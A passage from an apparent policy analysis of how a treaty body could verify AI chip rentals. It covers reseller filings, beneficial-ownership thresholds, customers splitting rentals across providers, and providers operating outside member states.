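The i2 Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the 2024 proposal's definition of a provider "ignores market realities on customer information access". The objection applies equally to a chip count, because a provider that sells through resellers often has no dealings with the final customer and may be unable to supply the name.

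Resellers do have the names, and if they file their own lines, the treaty body can check that the chips a reseller rents match the chips it rents out. If a provider lists 3,000 chips for a reseller and the reseller reports customers for only 2,500, the other 500 count as the reseller's own use and go to its parent's state. That state would want to know why its total had risen, and it has legal authority over the reseller.

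In the first example, without the reseller's file, the provider would have listed the 3,000 chips under P, where the reseller is registered. Its figure for C's companies in H would have been 42,000, against C's 40,000. That difference is within the margin, so nobody would have asked C about it. P would have received a puzzling query instead, because the providers would have shown 18,000 chips for its companies in H and P had declared 15,000.

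Hidden parents are harder to deal with. Egan and Heim quote the American definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. If five investors from C each held 20 percent of a firm in H, none would meet the ownership threshold. An agreement concerned with states could add up the holdings from each state, which would put C's share at 100 percent.

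*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes commercial tools that search company filings for such links, but recommends them for screening buyers before a sale, not for continuous monitoring. Ownership can change during a five-year lease, so the provider would have to repeat the search before each reporting date. Even a perfect search would miss an arrangement like NowNaw's, because the reported user owns no part of the firm.

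Customers can also divide their rentals among many providers so that each rental is too small to be reported. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a customer refused by one provider can spread its computing over several providers or countries. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to detect this, but they note that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. A treaty body could add up each customer's rentals itself if providers also reported small rentals to it.

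H can make the yearly file a condition of a foreign provider's permit to operate there, even if the provider's home state has not joined the agreement. If a provider from P runs a data center in a non-member state, P can still demand the records from the company, although the host's secrecy laws may forbid the company to hand them over.

When the provider and the data center are both outside the agreement, member governments have little power over either. Member states that make chips could require customer records as a condition of sale, as the US rule of January 2026 did with customer checks for certain exports to China. This would work for new chips as long as the buyer still needed the next shipment, but it would not cover chips that the provider already owned or bought from a maker outside the agreement.
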